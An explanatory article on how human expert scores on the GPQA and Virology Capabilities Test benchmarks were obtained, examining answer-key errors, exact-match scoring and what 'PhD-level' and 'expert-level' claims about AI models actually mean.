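# Expert accuracy on graduate-level question benchmarks and "PhD-level" capability claims

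## What are GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test, and why do their human scores matter?

GPQA and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) are sets of difficult science questions. AI developers and safety researchers test language models on them and compare the models' scores with those of human specialists. Claims that a model has "PhD-level" or "expert-level" knowledge are often based on such comparisons.

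OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8% on the VCT, according to *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, an account by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that developed the test. SecureBio describes this as "expert-level" because the virologists who took the test averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. A model can therefore earn the label while getting more than half of the questions wrong, since the label depends as much on the virologists' score as on the model's.

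### What a benchmark consists of

In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), GPQA's lead author, David Rein, describes a benchmark as a set of tasks that researchers give an AI system, counting how many it gets right. Models typically do very poorly on a new benchmark. Developers then improve them until scores reach 100%, or stall below it because some questions contain errors. The benchmark is then "saturated" and no longer separates a good model from a better one.

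The answer key lists the answers that earn credit. A hard question about a failed experiment can't be settled with a calculator, as a sum can, so the question writers and their reviewers set the key, which reflects their judgement and occasionally their mistakes. SecureBio acknowledges that the key to each VCT scenario represents what a few virologists agreed was the right way to solve the problem.

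A score is easier to interpret alongside the chance level and the expert baseline. The chance level is the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when each question has four options and one right answer. The expert baseline is the score of human experts on the same test, which people compare with a model's score.

### GPQA

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions, each with four options and one correct answer. The benchmark has 448 questions, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). "Google-proof" means that searching the web helps people from outside the field only a little. Highly skilled people from other fields spent more than half an hour per question on average, with unrestricted web access, and got only 34% right. Experts in the relevant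 field got 65%.

Most comparisons between models use GPQA Diamond, a smaller set of 198 questions that remained after the GPQA team filtered on expert and non-expert answers. The human score usually quoted for Diamond is 69.7%, for instance in *GPQA*, a documentation page for the UK government's implementation of the test. This is why people quote "65 to 70%" for PhD-level scientists.

In The Transcript Desk's *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, an edited transcript of a podcast conversation, Rein says that a major motivation for GPQA was scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise a system that knows more than they do. He did not set out to certify models. Suppose a historian is supervising a model that answers a question in quantum chemistry. The historian cannot tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one, even after half an hour of searching. Researchers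 would like methods that help the historian reach the truth anyway, perhaps by having two models argue opposite sides in front of them. To test such a method, researchers need questions that the supervisor cannot answer unaided but that someone else can reliably answer.

GPQA fits that need well. The expert writers supply the answer key, skilled non-experts stand in for the supervisor, and a method of supervision is good to the extent that it raises the non-experts' accuracy above 34%. The experiment relies on the gap between experts and non-experts, so it works just as well if the experts' 65% is a poor measure of what someone with a doctorate knows.

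The phrase "PhD-level" has some basis in how Rein talks about the test. Speaking to AXRP, he called the questions roughly PhD-level and said that models had mostly saturated them. He was describing the questions, but people go further without noticing and conclude that a model which answers them is itself at the level of a PhD. In the same conversation, transcribed by The Transcript Desk, Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation organisation METR, recalled that a few years earlier benchmarks supposedly put models at PhD level while the models were still no help to anyone who tried to use them. She also granted that models were expert-level at some things, such as question answering.

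### The Virology Capabilities Test

The VCT came out of work on preventing pandemics. Virology is dual-use, meaning that the knowledge that helps a laboratory develop a vaccine could also help somebody misuse a virus. SecureBio therefore wanted to know how much practical help a model could give someone doing virology. It found the usual exam-style benchmarks unsuitable because they mostly test whether a model can retrieve academic facts. Laboratory work goes wrong in ways that textbooks rarely cover, and researchers learn to deal with these problems in lab meetings and hallway conversations. The VCT tries to measure this tacit knowledge.

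The test has 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. Each describes an experimental situation, and the person or model answering must determine what went wrong or what to do next. Bryce Cai, who works on SecureBio's AI team, says in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that the question supplies the necessary information about a laboratory problem, and the model has to work out which factors matter.

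SecureBio wanted questions that are relevant to competent laboratory work and that a web search cannot answer. Other experts reviewed each question, and the team removed those that non-experts could answer by searching. The questions cover virology methods with dual-use potential and closely related methods. They exclude general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that SecureBio judged too hazardous to include. The remaining techniques are all standard ones that laboratories use every day for beneficial research. A high score is thus evidence that a model can troubleshoot this kind of work, but SecureBio states that the test does not measure hazardousness as such.

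Troubleshooting is closer to a virologist's job than most of what GPQA covers, but the VCT is still a written test. Cai points out that it covers only single-turn exchanges, so the model answers once and no one can follow up if its suggestion fails. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which evaluates the company's own open-weight model, adds that the VCT does not directly assess whether anyone carries out an experiment successfully or whether a model's help improves a user's results.

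The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) now has a second edition, VCT-V2, dated July 2026, which Reflection AI used. It has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only. Experts scored 21.1% on the text-only part, close to the original edition's 22.1%, but on a different set of questions. A recent VCT score may come from either edition.

### Choosing one answer and choosing every answer

The two tests also differ in format, and this matters a good deal for what a percentage means. Here is an invented question in the GPQA format, far easier than a real one:

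*A hiker boils water in an open pot at 3,000 metres. The thermometer shows about 90 °C, and the water gets no hotter however long it boils. Why?*

- A. The cold mountain air cools the pot as fast as the stove heats it.
- B. The air pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature.
- C. Water at that height holds less dissolved oxygen.
- D. Thermometers read low in thin air.

The answer is B. Someone who has forgotten the physics still has a one-in-four chance of guessing it, and a better chance if they rule out D as implausible.

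Now an invented question in the VCT format, with baking in place of virology:

*A baker's white loaf came out dense and barely rose. The baker stirred yeast from a packet opened two years ago into water just off the boil, then left the dough for 40 minutes in a cold kitchen. Which of these changes would probably help? Select all that apply.*

1. Use fresh yeast.
2. Let the water cool to lukewarm before adding the yeast.
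3. Give the dough more time to rise.
4. Bake the loaf in a darker tin.
5. Brush the crust with milk.

The correct answers are 1, 2 and 3. A baker who selects only 1 and 2 has found the two worst mistakes and made no false claim, but scores zero, the same as someone who selects only 5.

This is exact-match scoring, which gives credit only if the answer includes every correct statement and no others. Reflection AI writes it as a comparison between the set of statements selected and the set in the key. A question scores 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise, and the test score is the average over all questions.

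The baking question also shows that one debatable line in the answer key can decide whether an answer gets credit. A reasonable baker might think 40 minutes is plenty with fresh yeast and lukewarm water, and so leave out statement 3. That baker would get no credit despite knowing how to rescue the loaf.

Guessing rarely works under this rule. Each statement is either selected or not, so five statements allow 32 (2⁵) different selections, and a person flipping a coin for each statement would get the right selection about 3% of the time. Questions in VCT-V2 have between four and ten statements, so the chance of guessing correctly ranges from about 6% (one in 16) with four statements to about 0.1% (one in 1,024) with ten.

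### The human scores side by side

| Test | Who answered | Average score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Experts in the question's field, with a PhD or working towards one | 65% | 25% |
| GPQA | Skilled non-experts with web access | 34% | 25% |
| VCT | Virologists, on questions from their own areas of expertise | 22.1% | about 0.1% to 6%, by number of statements |

The GPQA experts' 65% accuracy is for the full pool of questions collected, before any filtering. According to the trade publication eWeek, the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test had internet access.

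The third column doesn't show that virologists know their subject less well than outsiders know physics, because a large part of the outsiders' 34% is probably luck. Random guessing would score 25%, only nine points lower. As a crude model, suppose that a person either knows the answer to a GPQA question or guesses blindly among the four options. If the person knows a share *k* of the answers, the expected score is *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*). A score of 65% then corresponds to knowing about 53% of the answers, and a score of 34% to knowing 12%. The exact values are unreliable, since real people rule out options and have hunches.

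Lucky guesses can account for hardly any of the virologists' 22.1%. But exact-match scoring gives no credit for partial knowledge, so a virologist who identifies two of three correct answers gets the same zero as one who identifies none. The two tests' scoring methods lose different information, so no simple conversion turns a VCT score into a GPQA score.

### Why anyone wants a human line

A raw percentage has no meaning by itself, because whoever writes a test can make it as hard as they like. Reflection AI's results for its model Beam show this nicely. Beam scored 48.5% on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, which covers routine laboratory knowledge, and 37.9% on World-Class Biology, a set of advanced research problems with free-form answers. Going by the percentages, Beam is better at the first. The human reference scores that SecureBio supplied were 33% for the first test and 14%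 for the second, so Beam got about one and a half times the reference on the routine questions and 2.7 times the reference on the advanced ones. Against people, its weaker result is the more impressive one. (The comparison is rough. SecureBio describes the 33% as above the experts' median and the 14% as above their mean, and the biologists who took the routine test answered only questions matched to their expertise.)

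A safety team wants to know whether a model can now give a stranger the kind of help that used to require finding a specialist and persuading them to cooperate. Specialists' scores on the same questions are the most direct comparison a written test can offer, which is why SecureBio recruited virologists and matched questions to their fields. Comparing a model with last year's model shows progress, but not whether either is good enough to matter, and a perfect score is a poor target when the answer key contains errors.

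The virologists' average score of 22.1% is an imperfect measure of what they know and a worse one of what they can do at work. It doesn't mean that they understand about a fifth of virology. It also averages the scores of individuals, while the virologist who wrote SecureBio's account remembers relying on colleagues during a PhD. When an experiment failed, the virologist would show several of them pictures of the cells or gels and pages from the lab notebook, describe what to try next, and hear what they thought.

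## Where do GPQA's expert scores come from, and what do the missed questions mean?

GPQA's 65% expert score is a by-product of experts checking one another's questions for mistakes. David Rein explains the procedure in a post on an NYU blog, which he wrote after people on Twitter found an error in one of the physics questions and started to doubt the whole dataset. Rein conceded the error and said he expected many more questions to contain mistakes, perhaps up to a third of all those the team had collected. If he is right, some of the experts' answers were marked wrong only because the answer key was faulty.

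### How the team wrote and checked a question

Six people worked on each question. An expert wrote it and marked one option as correct. Another expert in the same field, called an expert validator, then tried to answer it, to test whether a second specialist would arrive at the writer's answer. Validators also left comments, some of which show that they learned the writer's answer after giving their own. The writer could then revise the question once. A second expert validator answered the revised version, and three skilled non-experts tried it with web access.

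The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. Rein's NYU post gives a rough breakdown of the labour: 30 minutes to write a question, 15 minutes for each of the two expert validations and 20 minutes for each of the three non-expert attempts. That makes two hours, or about $200 a question. The dataset cost about $120,000 in all, not counting Rein's salary, which at that rate would pay for some 600 questions. (The benchmark has 448, but the team also paid for questions that it later filtered out.)

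The non-experts spent more than 35 minutes on each question, over twice the 15 minutes allotted to an expert validator in the breakdown, partly out of interest and partly because the team offered large bonuses for correct answers. A chemist who meets an unfamiliar problem at work can return to it the next day or ask a colleague. The 65% is the accuracy specialists reached with roughly a quarter of an hour per question, on questions that another specialist had written to be hard.

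Rein thinks giving the experts much more time could easily have cost a high six-figure or even seven-figure sum. He also found it hard to recruit people with serious expertise. Most already have good jobs and don't need extra income, so a project like this has to appeal to their interest in AI evaluation. The baseline therefore reflects the performance of specialists who were willing to do the work, and they may not be the strongest in their fields.

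### Where 65%, 74% and 69.7% come from

The 65% is the expert validators' accuracy on the unfiltered pool of questions, and the 74% is based on the same answers. Rein recounts that the team read every expert validator's response. In 25% of the cases where a validator's answer differed from the question writer's, the validator either said the mistake was their own or made that clear when describing it. Counting those answers as correct adds a quarter of the missing 35 points, or 8.75 points, which brings 65% to about 74%.

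The second figure, 74%, is the expert agreement, the share of questions on which validators either gave the writer's answer or later recognised their own mistake. Because it includes those recognised mistakes, it isn't the validators' accuracy. Rein uses it to estimate how many of the questions have one objectively correct answer.

The adjustment relies on what validators wrote after they had seen the question writer's answer. Some may have conceded a mistake too easily after reading a confident explanation, which would make the adjusted figure too high. It would be too low if others made mistakes and didn't say so. Nobody has measured how often either happened.

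The 69.7% figure comes from a different group of experts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its o1 model, reports that the company recruited experts with PhDs to answer the GPQA Diamond questions and that o1 outscored them with 77.3%. The text doesn't state the experts' score, which people usually quote as 69.7%, or how many experts took part, how long they had, whether they could search the web, or whether each answered only questions from their own field.

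| Figure | Whose answers | Which questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | All questions collected | Accuracy |
| 74% | The same validators | The same questions | Agreement: correct answers plus admitted mistakes |
| 69.7% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | The 198 Diamond questions | Accuracy |

### Why Diamond needed a fresh group of experts

Two expert validators had already answered each Diamond question, but the GPQA team used their answers to choose the questions, so OpenAI had reason to recruit its own experts. According to Rein, a question qualified if both expert validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Most non-experts also had to get the question wrong.

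GPQA's filtering inflates its validators' accuracy, much as a teacher would inflate a class average by deleting every question the class got wrong. A simplified example shows roughly how large the effect can be. Suppose that all questions are equally hard, that every expert has a 65% chance of answering any of them correctly, and that a quarter of the wrong answers are mistakes that the expert admits. Two validators will both be right on about 42% of the questions. On about another 11%, one will be right and the other will admit a mistake. The team keeps these two groups, a little over half of the questions, and discards the rest. The validators' accuracy on the kept questions is 89%, but a third expert of the same ability would score 65% on them on average.

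Real questions vary in difficulty and some are faulty, so the filter removes many that no expert could have answered as the writer did, in addition to favoring questions that validators got right by luck. Experts new to the questions should therefore find Diamond somewhat easier than the full pool, but harder than the validators' scores on it suggest. OpenAI's experts had no part in choosing the questions, so their score is the better baseline for Diamond, even though OpenAI disclosed little about how it obtained the score.

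### How the labels drift

People often cite these numbers for the wrong questions or the wrong group. A prominent example is the *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models. The page describes Diamond as the 198 most challenging GPQA questions, on which PhD experts reach 65% and skilled non-experts 34%.

The 65% expert score is for the full pool. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, a question entered Diamond only if most non-experts answered it incorrectly. If the filter worked that way, the 34% non-expert score can't be right for Diamond. Each question had three non-experts, so at most one of them can have been right. Their average on Diamond therefore can't exceed 33.3%, and it must be well below that if all three failed on many of the questions.

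The label "most challenging" is also misleading, because the filter favoured questions that were hard for outsiders but answerable by specialists. It excluded questions that both expert validators got wrong, which may include the hardest ones in the pool.

The UK government's documentation page, *GPQA*, has two baselines. Its introduction gives 65% for PhD-level experts, while its notes give a human baseline of 69.7%. The notes attribute the second figure to the original GPQA paper, but it comes from people OpenAI recruited. The page also reports that GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% on Diamond in a December 2025 test, which roughly matches the first baseline and is 4.5 points below the second.

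In Rein's account, the 74% is the experts' accuracy after discounting mistakes they later identified in their own answers. Zollicoffer and colleagues instead say that it discounts questions the experts later identified as flawed. The difference matters because an expert who admits a mistake is supporting the question's validity. Zollicoffer and colleagues also state that both experts had to answer correctly for a question to enter Diamond, but questions could also qualify with one correct answer and one admitted mistake.

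The best models now score about 96%, so a difference of a few points in the experts' score no longer affects who is ahead, but it matters a good deal for what we can infer about the experts from that score.

### What the missed 35% consists of

A validator's answer can differ from the key because the question is faulty, because the validator slipped, or because the validator doesn't know enough.

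*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) sorts the faults in benchmark questions into ambiguity, incorrect answer keys and grading problems, where software marks a correct answer wrong because of its format. Grading problems should be rare on GPQA, since the software only has to read off a letter, but ambiguity and incorrect keys are harder to rule out. Among the questions the paper examined, many keys treated depreciation or percentage growth as a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Other questions were unclear about timing or units, so readers had to guess the writer's assumptions. Careful reviewers can miss such faults. An expert who followed the paper's statistical leads found 16 invalid questions that an earlier clean-up had missed.

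Gaps in knowledge are the least surprising reason experts miss questions. Rein points out that experts can know different things even within a subfield. Two organic chemists may have spent their careers on different families of reactions, and each could write a question that the other can't answer.

The GPQA team counted only the admitted slips, which account for 8.75 of the 35 points. How the other 26 points divide between faulty questions and gaps in knowledge is unknown, but a simple calculation shows how much depends on it. Let *q* be the share of questions that are sound, and *a* the experts' accuracy on sound questions. On a faulty question, suppose that an expert matches the key only by chance, one time in four. The overall score is then

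0.65 = *q* × *a* + 0.25 × (1 − *q*)

If 74% of the questions are sound, experts match faulty keys on 0.25 × 0.26 = 6.5% of all questions. The remaining 58.5 points must come from the sound questions, so *a* = 0.585 / 0.74 = 79%. If 95% are sound, the same steps give *a* = 0.6375 / 0.95 = 67%. Assuming all the admitted slips happened on sound questions, the 35 missed points divide as follows.

| Share of questions that are sound | Experts' accuracy on sound questions | Missed because the question is faulty | Missed through an admitted slip | Missed for other reasons, mainly gaps in knowledge |
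|---|---|---|---|---|
| 74% | 79% | 19.5 points | 8.75 points | 6.75 points |
| 95% | 67% | 3.75 points | 8.75 points | 22.5 points |

A score of 65% fits both rows. The specialists lacked the necessary knowledge on about one question in fifteen in the first row and on more than one in five in the second.

Lucky guesses make the score harder to interpret. The earlier correction for guessing assumed that every question was sound and put the share of answers experts knew at 53%. If we instead assume that experts never miss a sound question, solving the equation for *q* with *a* = 1 puts the share of sound questions at 53% too. So a score of 65% could come from experts who know about half the answers on a flawless test, or from experts who know every answer on a test where nearly half the questions are broken. The score alone can't distinguish these cases, though neither is believable. Applying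 the guessing correction to the accuracies in the table gives 72% known in the first row and 56% in the second, again counting only sound questions.

The score of OpenAI's experts provides a rough outside check. If the filtering removed nearly all the faulty questions, a new expert's score on Diamond should be close to *a*. Putting the OpenAI experts' 69.7% into the equation for *a* gives a *q* of about 89%, which would mean that about 11% of the original pool was faulty, well under the 26% that expert agreement suggests. This is weak evidence because the filter on non-experts' answers made Diamond harder, the filter on experts' answers made it easier, and OpenAI's recruits may have been better or worse matched to their questions than GPQA's validators were.

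Evidence from another test makes the higher fault rate more plausible. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, had experts examine the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a later benchmark of expert-written questions. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, a forum post on the findings, peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 points. FutureHouse blamed the question writers' incentives. The rate doesn't carry over to GPQA, which was a different project, but experts can evidently write a test with that many faulty answers.

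### Expert agreement as an accuracy ceiling

Rein's NYU post uses the fault rate to interpret model scores. Suppose that 26% of the questions in the full pool contain mistakes, and that models learn to answer the sound questions before they learn to give the "correct" answers to the others. Then a rising score means that models are getting better at science questions until they reach 74%, after which part of any gain probably comes from matching faulty answer keys. Expert agreement therefore estimates the accuracy ceiling, the score above which differences between models no longer reflect only their ability to answer science questions.

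In Rein's view, mistakes reduce a benchmark's range at the top but leave results below the ceiling intact. He was answering people who thought that one bad question discredited the dataset. He cares more about validity, or whether a test measures what its makers want to measure. He argues that a team that scrapes questions from the internet or has a model generate them may get very high agreement and still test the wrong thing.

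The argument works well as a defence of imperfect benchmarks, but the 74% ceiling is less reliable, because the agreement rate doesn't separate faulty questions from sound ones that validators couldn't answer. If 95% of the pool is sound, as in the second row of the table, agreement is still 74%, because it excludes the 22.5% of the pool that is sound but that validators couldn't answer. The ceiling would then be about 20 points too low. Even if only 74% of the questions were sound, a model could score 80.5% by answering all of those correctly and guessing on the rest, without predicting anyone's mistakes.

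Rein puts the ceiling higher for Diamond. On every question there, at least one expert validator chose the writer's answer, and any validator who didn't had made a demonstrable mistake. Because a validator can reach the writer's answer for the wrong reason, this doesn't guarantee that all 198 questions are sound, and Rein places the true share somewhere between 74% and 100%. He guesses that such false agreement is rare, but says this is an intuition he has no measurements to support. The only check he can think of is to have the writers and validators discuss each question together.

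The equation from before gives a rough idea of how rare it might be. Take the gloomier case, in which 26% of the pool is faulty and experts score 79% on the rest. Two experts who match faulty keys only by chance will both do so one time in 16. They will both be right on a sound question about 62% of the time. Among the questions that both answered "correctly", the faulty share is then

(0.26 × 0.0625) / (0.26 × 0.0625 + 0.74 × 0.62) ≈ 3%

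which on a set of 198 would be about seven questions. This supports Rein's intuition, but it assumes that the two experts err independently of each other and of the writer. If all of them learned the same misconception in graduate school, they will agree on the same wrong answer. Let experts match faulty keys half the time in place of a quarter, and the share rises to about 15%.

### The physics question that started the argument

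The question that people complained about on Twitter referred to the Kraus operators of a quantum state, but states don't have Kraus operators. They are a set of matrices that describe a quantum channel, which is a process, such as noise, that turns one state into another.

The second expert validator noticed the bad wording and proposed a better version, but the single round of revision was already over, so the bad wording stayed. According to Rein, one of the formulas was also wrong. The first expert validator did not object to the question, however. "I made a careless mistake, indeed," the validator wrote, explaining that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options met certain mathematical conditions. After the dataset came out, a physicist told Rein that the intended answer was still recognisable, partly because of completeness, the condition that ensures the probabilities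 add up to 1.

A question can therefore contain two mistakes and still have an answer that specialists converge on. This question counts as sound in the calculations above because an expert can do much better than chance on it. The first validator's comment is also the kind of admission that raises agreement from 65% to 74%, yet the question it supported was wrong in two places. Expert agreement measures whether specialists can find the writer's answer, not whether the question is free of errors.

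Rein argues that a model scoring well above the ceiling must be getting better at working out what a question's writer meant despite the mistake. He considers this a useful skill, since plenty of work involves understanding other people's errors, though such a score is no longer purely a measure of scientific ability.

### The ceiling and scores of 96%

Current models score far above 74%. Artificial Analysis lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% on Diamond. In September 2026, the *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, another independent tester, ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 95.45%, equivalent to 189 of the 198 questions.

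If a model answers every sound Diamond question correctly and can only guess at the faulty ones, at least 95% of the questions must be sound for it to reach 96.3%. That means at most about ten are faulty, and fewer if the model makes any mistakes on sound questions. If only 74% of Diamond were sound, a model that answered all the sound questions correctly would still have to match the key on about 86% of the faulty ones to reach 96.3%.

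That second possibility is hard to believe unless most of the mistakes resemble the Kraus question, where a good physicist can see what the writer meant, or the model learned the answer key in training. Assuming the models didn't memorise the answers, the scores support Rein's guess that Diamond's ceiling is well above 74% and suggest that the models have now roughly reached it.

A model that scores 96.3% on GPQA Diamond misses about seven questions, some of which may have faulty keys. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flags questions on which stronger models disagree with the key more than weaker ones do, a possible sign of a faulty key. It flagged six of the 165 Diamond questions it analysed, or 3.6%, slightly below the 4.6% rate across all 19,164 questions from the benchmarks in the audit.

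On the flagged questions, weaker models answer almost at random, while stronger ones agree on an answer that differs from the key. The audit attributes this to strong models choosing the kind of plausible wrong option that GPQA's writers included to mislead non-experts. A faulty key would produce the same pattern. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumed that GPQA's keys were correct, on the grounds that non-experts can't judge them reliably.

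One of the six questions asks which problems are the most common sources of hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The answer options are combinations of four candidates, including incompatible file formats and confusion over whether chromosome names begin with "chr". Which errors count as common or hard to spot depends on where a person has worked, so two competent geneticists could disagree without either lacking knowledge.

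The leading models' scores now differ by about as much as the uncertainty in the answer key. The one-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, third on Artificial Analysis' list, is two questions. Vals AI has stopped running Diamond on new models, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* calls GPQA clearly saturated. The check that Rein thought impractical for the whole dataset would be cheap for the few questions the best models still miss. At GPQA's rates, paying the writer and both expert validators for an hour on each of seven questions would cost about $2,100 in total.

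## How did expert virologists come to score 22%?

On GPQA, the experts who checked the questions also supplied the expert score. For the VCT, SecureBio had virologists write and review the questions first, and the 22.1% comes from virologists who then answered questions they hadn't written or reviewed. This is a cleaner way to get a baseline, but the result is harder to explain. The virologists could search the web and SecureBio picked questions to suit them, yet they got nearly four out of five wrong.

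### Writing the questions

SecureBio recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience. They averaged just under six years, roughly what someone has when finishing a doctorate or starting a first job after it. Many joined after receiving an email. Others joined after meeting the team at the American Society for Virology's 43rd annual meeting, where the unusual project was easier to explain.

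The Center for AI Safety, SecureBio's partner on the test, describes the people who created and validated the questions as PhD-level virologists in its newsletter *AISN 52 an expert virology benchmark*. That may well be true of the average recruit, but second-year doctoral students were also eligible.

The 68 expert contributors based their questions on things that had happened in their own laboratories. They submitted more than 500 questions, and 322 remained after double-blind review and the search test on non-experts.

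Accounts differ on how many virologists made the test. SecureBio's figure of 68 includes everyone who contributed to the original pool of questions. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers article by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, credits 57 virologists with co-developing the 322-question benchmark. Neither source explains the difference. My best guess is that 57 is the number of people whose questions are in the finished test, and that the other 11 had all of theirs removed.

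Eleven contributors could have ended up with no questions in the test if they had each submitted only one. A single question had about a 36% chance of being excluded, so about 30 people submitting one each would be enough to leave 11 with none.

SecureBio doesn't describe filtering questions by experts' answers, as was done for GPQA Diamond. A VCT question could therefore stay in the test even if almost no virologist outside the review would have given the writer's answer. This can't explain much of the gap between expert scores on the two tests, though, because GPQA's experts scored 65% before anyone filtered the questions.

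The choice of subject matter probably explains more of the low score. SecureBio says the test covers problems where virologists think "you're most likely to fail without experienced guidance". A contributor looking for a good question would naturally think of an experiment that had gone wrong in a puzzling way and had taken a while to solve.

### Sitting the test

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measures how much language models help people with little biology experience, and uses the virologists' scores for comparison. Several of its co-authors are from SecureBio. It reports that the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, hadn't seen the questions before, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Each question had between four and ten statements, scored by exact match.

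At that pace, the whole test would take 80 to 161 hours, or two to four working weeks. No virologist could realistically answer every question, so each got only some of them, matched to their expertise.

The virologists could not use language models, which is an obvious rule for a human baseline. They also could not consult colleagues, and this was a greater handicap because laboratories deal with this kind of problem by asking around. SecureBio likens the test to such a consultation. On that comparison, the person answering a VCT question is the colleague, and 22.1% is how often one colleague, answering alone, gives the full answer in the key.

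The test-takers seem to have come from the same pool as the people who made the test. According to AI Frontiers, experts received questions they hadn't helped write or review, a precaution that would be unnecessary if none of them had done either. If the pool was the same, the experience figures probably apply to the test-takers too, and the "expert virologist" of the baseline is typically someone with about six years in research, not the head of a laboratory.

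SecureBio's account doesn't say how many virologists sat the test, but its comparisons with models narrow the number down. A model can only outscore a whole number of people, so with ten virologists the possible results are 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. Together, SecureBio and AI Frontiers report that various models outscored 53%, 67%, 75%, 81%, 89% and 94% of the virologists. The smallest panel that could produce all six figures, after rounding, has 36 people, of whom the models would have outscored 19, 24, 27, 29, 32 and 34. The next sizes that fit are 64 and 72.

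The panel size is an inference, and one published figure doesn't fit it. AI Frontiers puts o3 in the 95th percentile, while SecureBio gives 94%, and no whole number out of 36 rounds to 95%. The two sources may have counted ties differently or used different versions of the results. A panel of a few dozen is still the most natural reading of the figures.

The number of questions each person answered is less clear. It depended on what each virologist declared, and it could be very small on SecureBio's tests. SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and its assessment mentions an expert who answered only two questions on World-Class Biology, where the only possible scores were therefore 0%, 50% and 100%. A virologist who answered five VCT questions and got one right would have scored 20%, close to the panel's average.

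### Questions to suit each virologist

The virologists declared their own areas of expertise, and SecureBio gave each of them questions on methods they counted among their top competencies, so questions outside their specialties don't explain the low score. A specialist in plant viruses, for example, has little reason to know how to rescue a culture of mouse cells. The same virologists would probably have scored below 22.1% on virology questions picked at random.

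The effect of matching questions to virologists' expertise depends on how narrow the areas were, and descriptions of them vary. SecureBio writes of "areas of expertise", the announcement *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* uses "sub-areas", and Cai calls them "narrow". If a virologist declared expertise in cell culture after growing one type of cell for six years, a question about a different type would count as a match, even though the person had never worked with it.

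It is also easy for virologists to declare an area of expertise. Someone who declares many areas will get questions from their weaker ones, while a more modest colleague who declares only one will get questions that are easier for them. SecureBio could check the matching by also giving each virologist some questions from outside their declared areas. If they did about as badly on both kinds, either the areas would be too broad or the questions would depend on something other than speciality.

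Laboratories differ in their practices, even when experts are perfectly matched to questions. When bacteria get into a flask of cells, some laboratories throw the flask away and thaw a fresh vial, while others try antibiotics first, especially if the cells are hard to replace. Two virologists with the same speciality and years of experience could therefore give opposite answers to a statement such as "add antibiotics and continue", each having seen their own approach work many times.

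### A few virologists' consensus

On the VCT, the question's writer and a few reviewers decided whether a statement belonged in the answer key. SecureBio concludes only from the 22.1% score that individual experts were worse than it had expected at identifying the expert consensus. The evidence supports this better than the stronger claim that virologists give bad advice.

Virologists from the same pool chose a different set of statements from the consensus key nearly four times out of five, so the key can hardly be what most of them would have answered unprompted. The review process may explain this. "Double-blind" means only that names are hidden, so the reviewer may still read the proposed answer along with the question. Agreeing with a sensible answer is much easier than arriving at exactly the same one alone. GPQA's validators had to answer before they saw the writer's choice, so their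 agreement is stronger evidence for it.

SecureBio also found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' key. It doesn't claim that the models were right, but these cases led it to ask how to measure progress on topics where expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. An experiment would be a better check on a question like the one about antibiotics, but running one for each of the 322 scenarios would cost far more than the test did.

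Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, think the questions are technical and specialised enough to reach the limits of expert consensus. But they reject the idea that half of the answer keys could be wrong, because SecureBio reviewed the questions extensively and a 50% error rate would be implausibly high compared with other benchmarks. They were responding to Anthropic, which had called the test saturated because a model had passed the expert baseline. If most of the answer keys are sound, a model can beat the experts' 22% and still be far from a perfect score.

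### Two sister tests

SecureBio has built two more tests modeled on the VCT. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers laboratory work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially concerning for misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers methods that a panel considered essential for any molecular biology laboratory, such as western blotting, a standard way to detect a particular protein in a sample. Neither test is public, according to *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). Both use exact-match scoring over four to ten statements, and experts answered subsets of questions matched to their expertise under the same conditions as on the VCT.

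| Test | Subject | Questions | Expert score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, first edition | Virology methods with dual-use potential | 322, of which 221 have an image | 22.1% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with human pathogens of concern | 100, text only | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory methods | 200, text only | 32.5% |

The expert scores for the sister tests come from Zhang and colleagues, who also give 22.2% for the VCT, compared with SecureBio's 22.1%. The question counts are for the releases Reflection AI used, but the experts may have answered earlier versions.

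Reflection AI quotes SecureBio as saying that 31% and 33% exceed the median expert's score on the two sister tests. If these are Zhang and colleagues' averages, allowing for rounding, then a minority of strong scorers pulled the averages up, and more than half of the experts scored below them. The 31% average would then overstate how well the typical expert did.

### Hard questions, strict scoring and local habits

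The low score could reflect difficult questions, exact-match scoring that gives no credit for near misses, or answer keys that follow the habits of particular laboratories. All three could be true at once, and exact-match scoring makes the effects of the other two worse.

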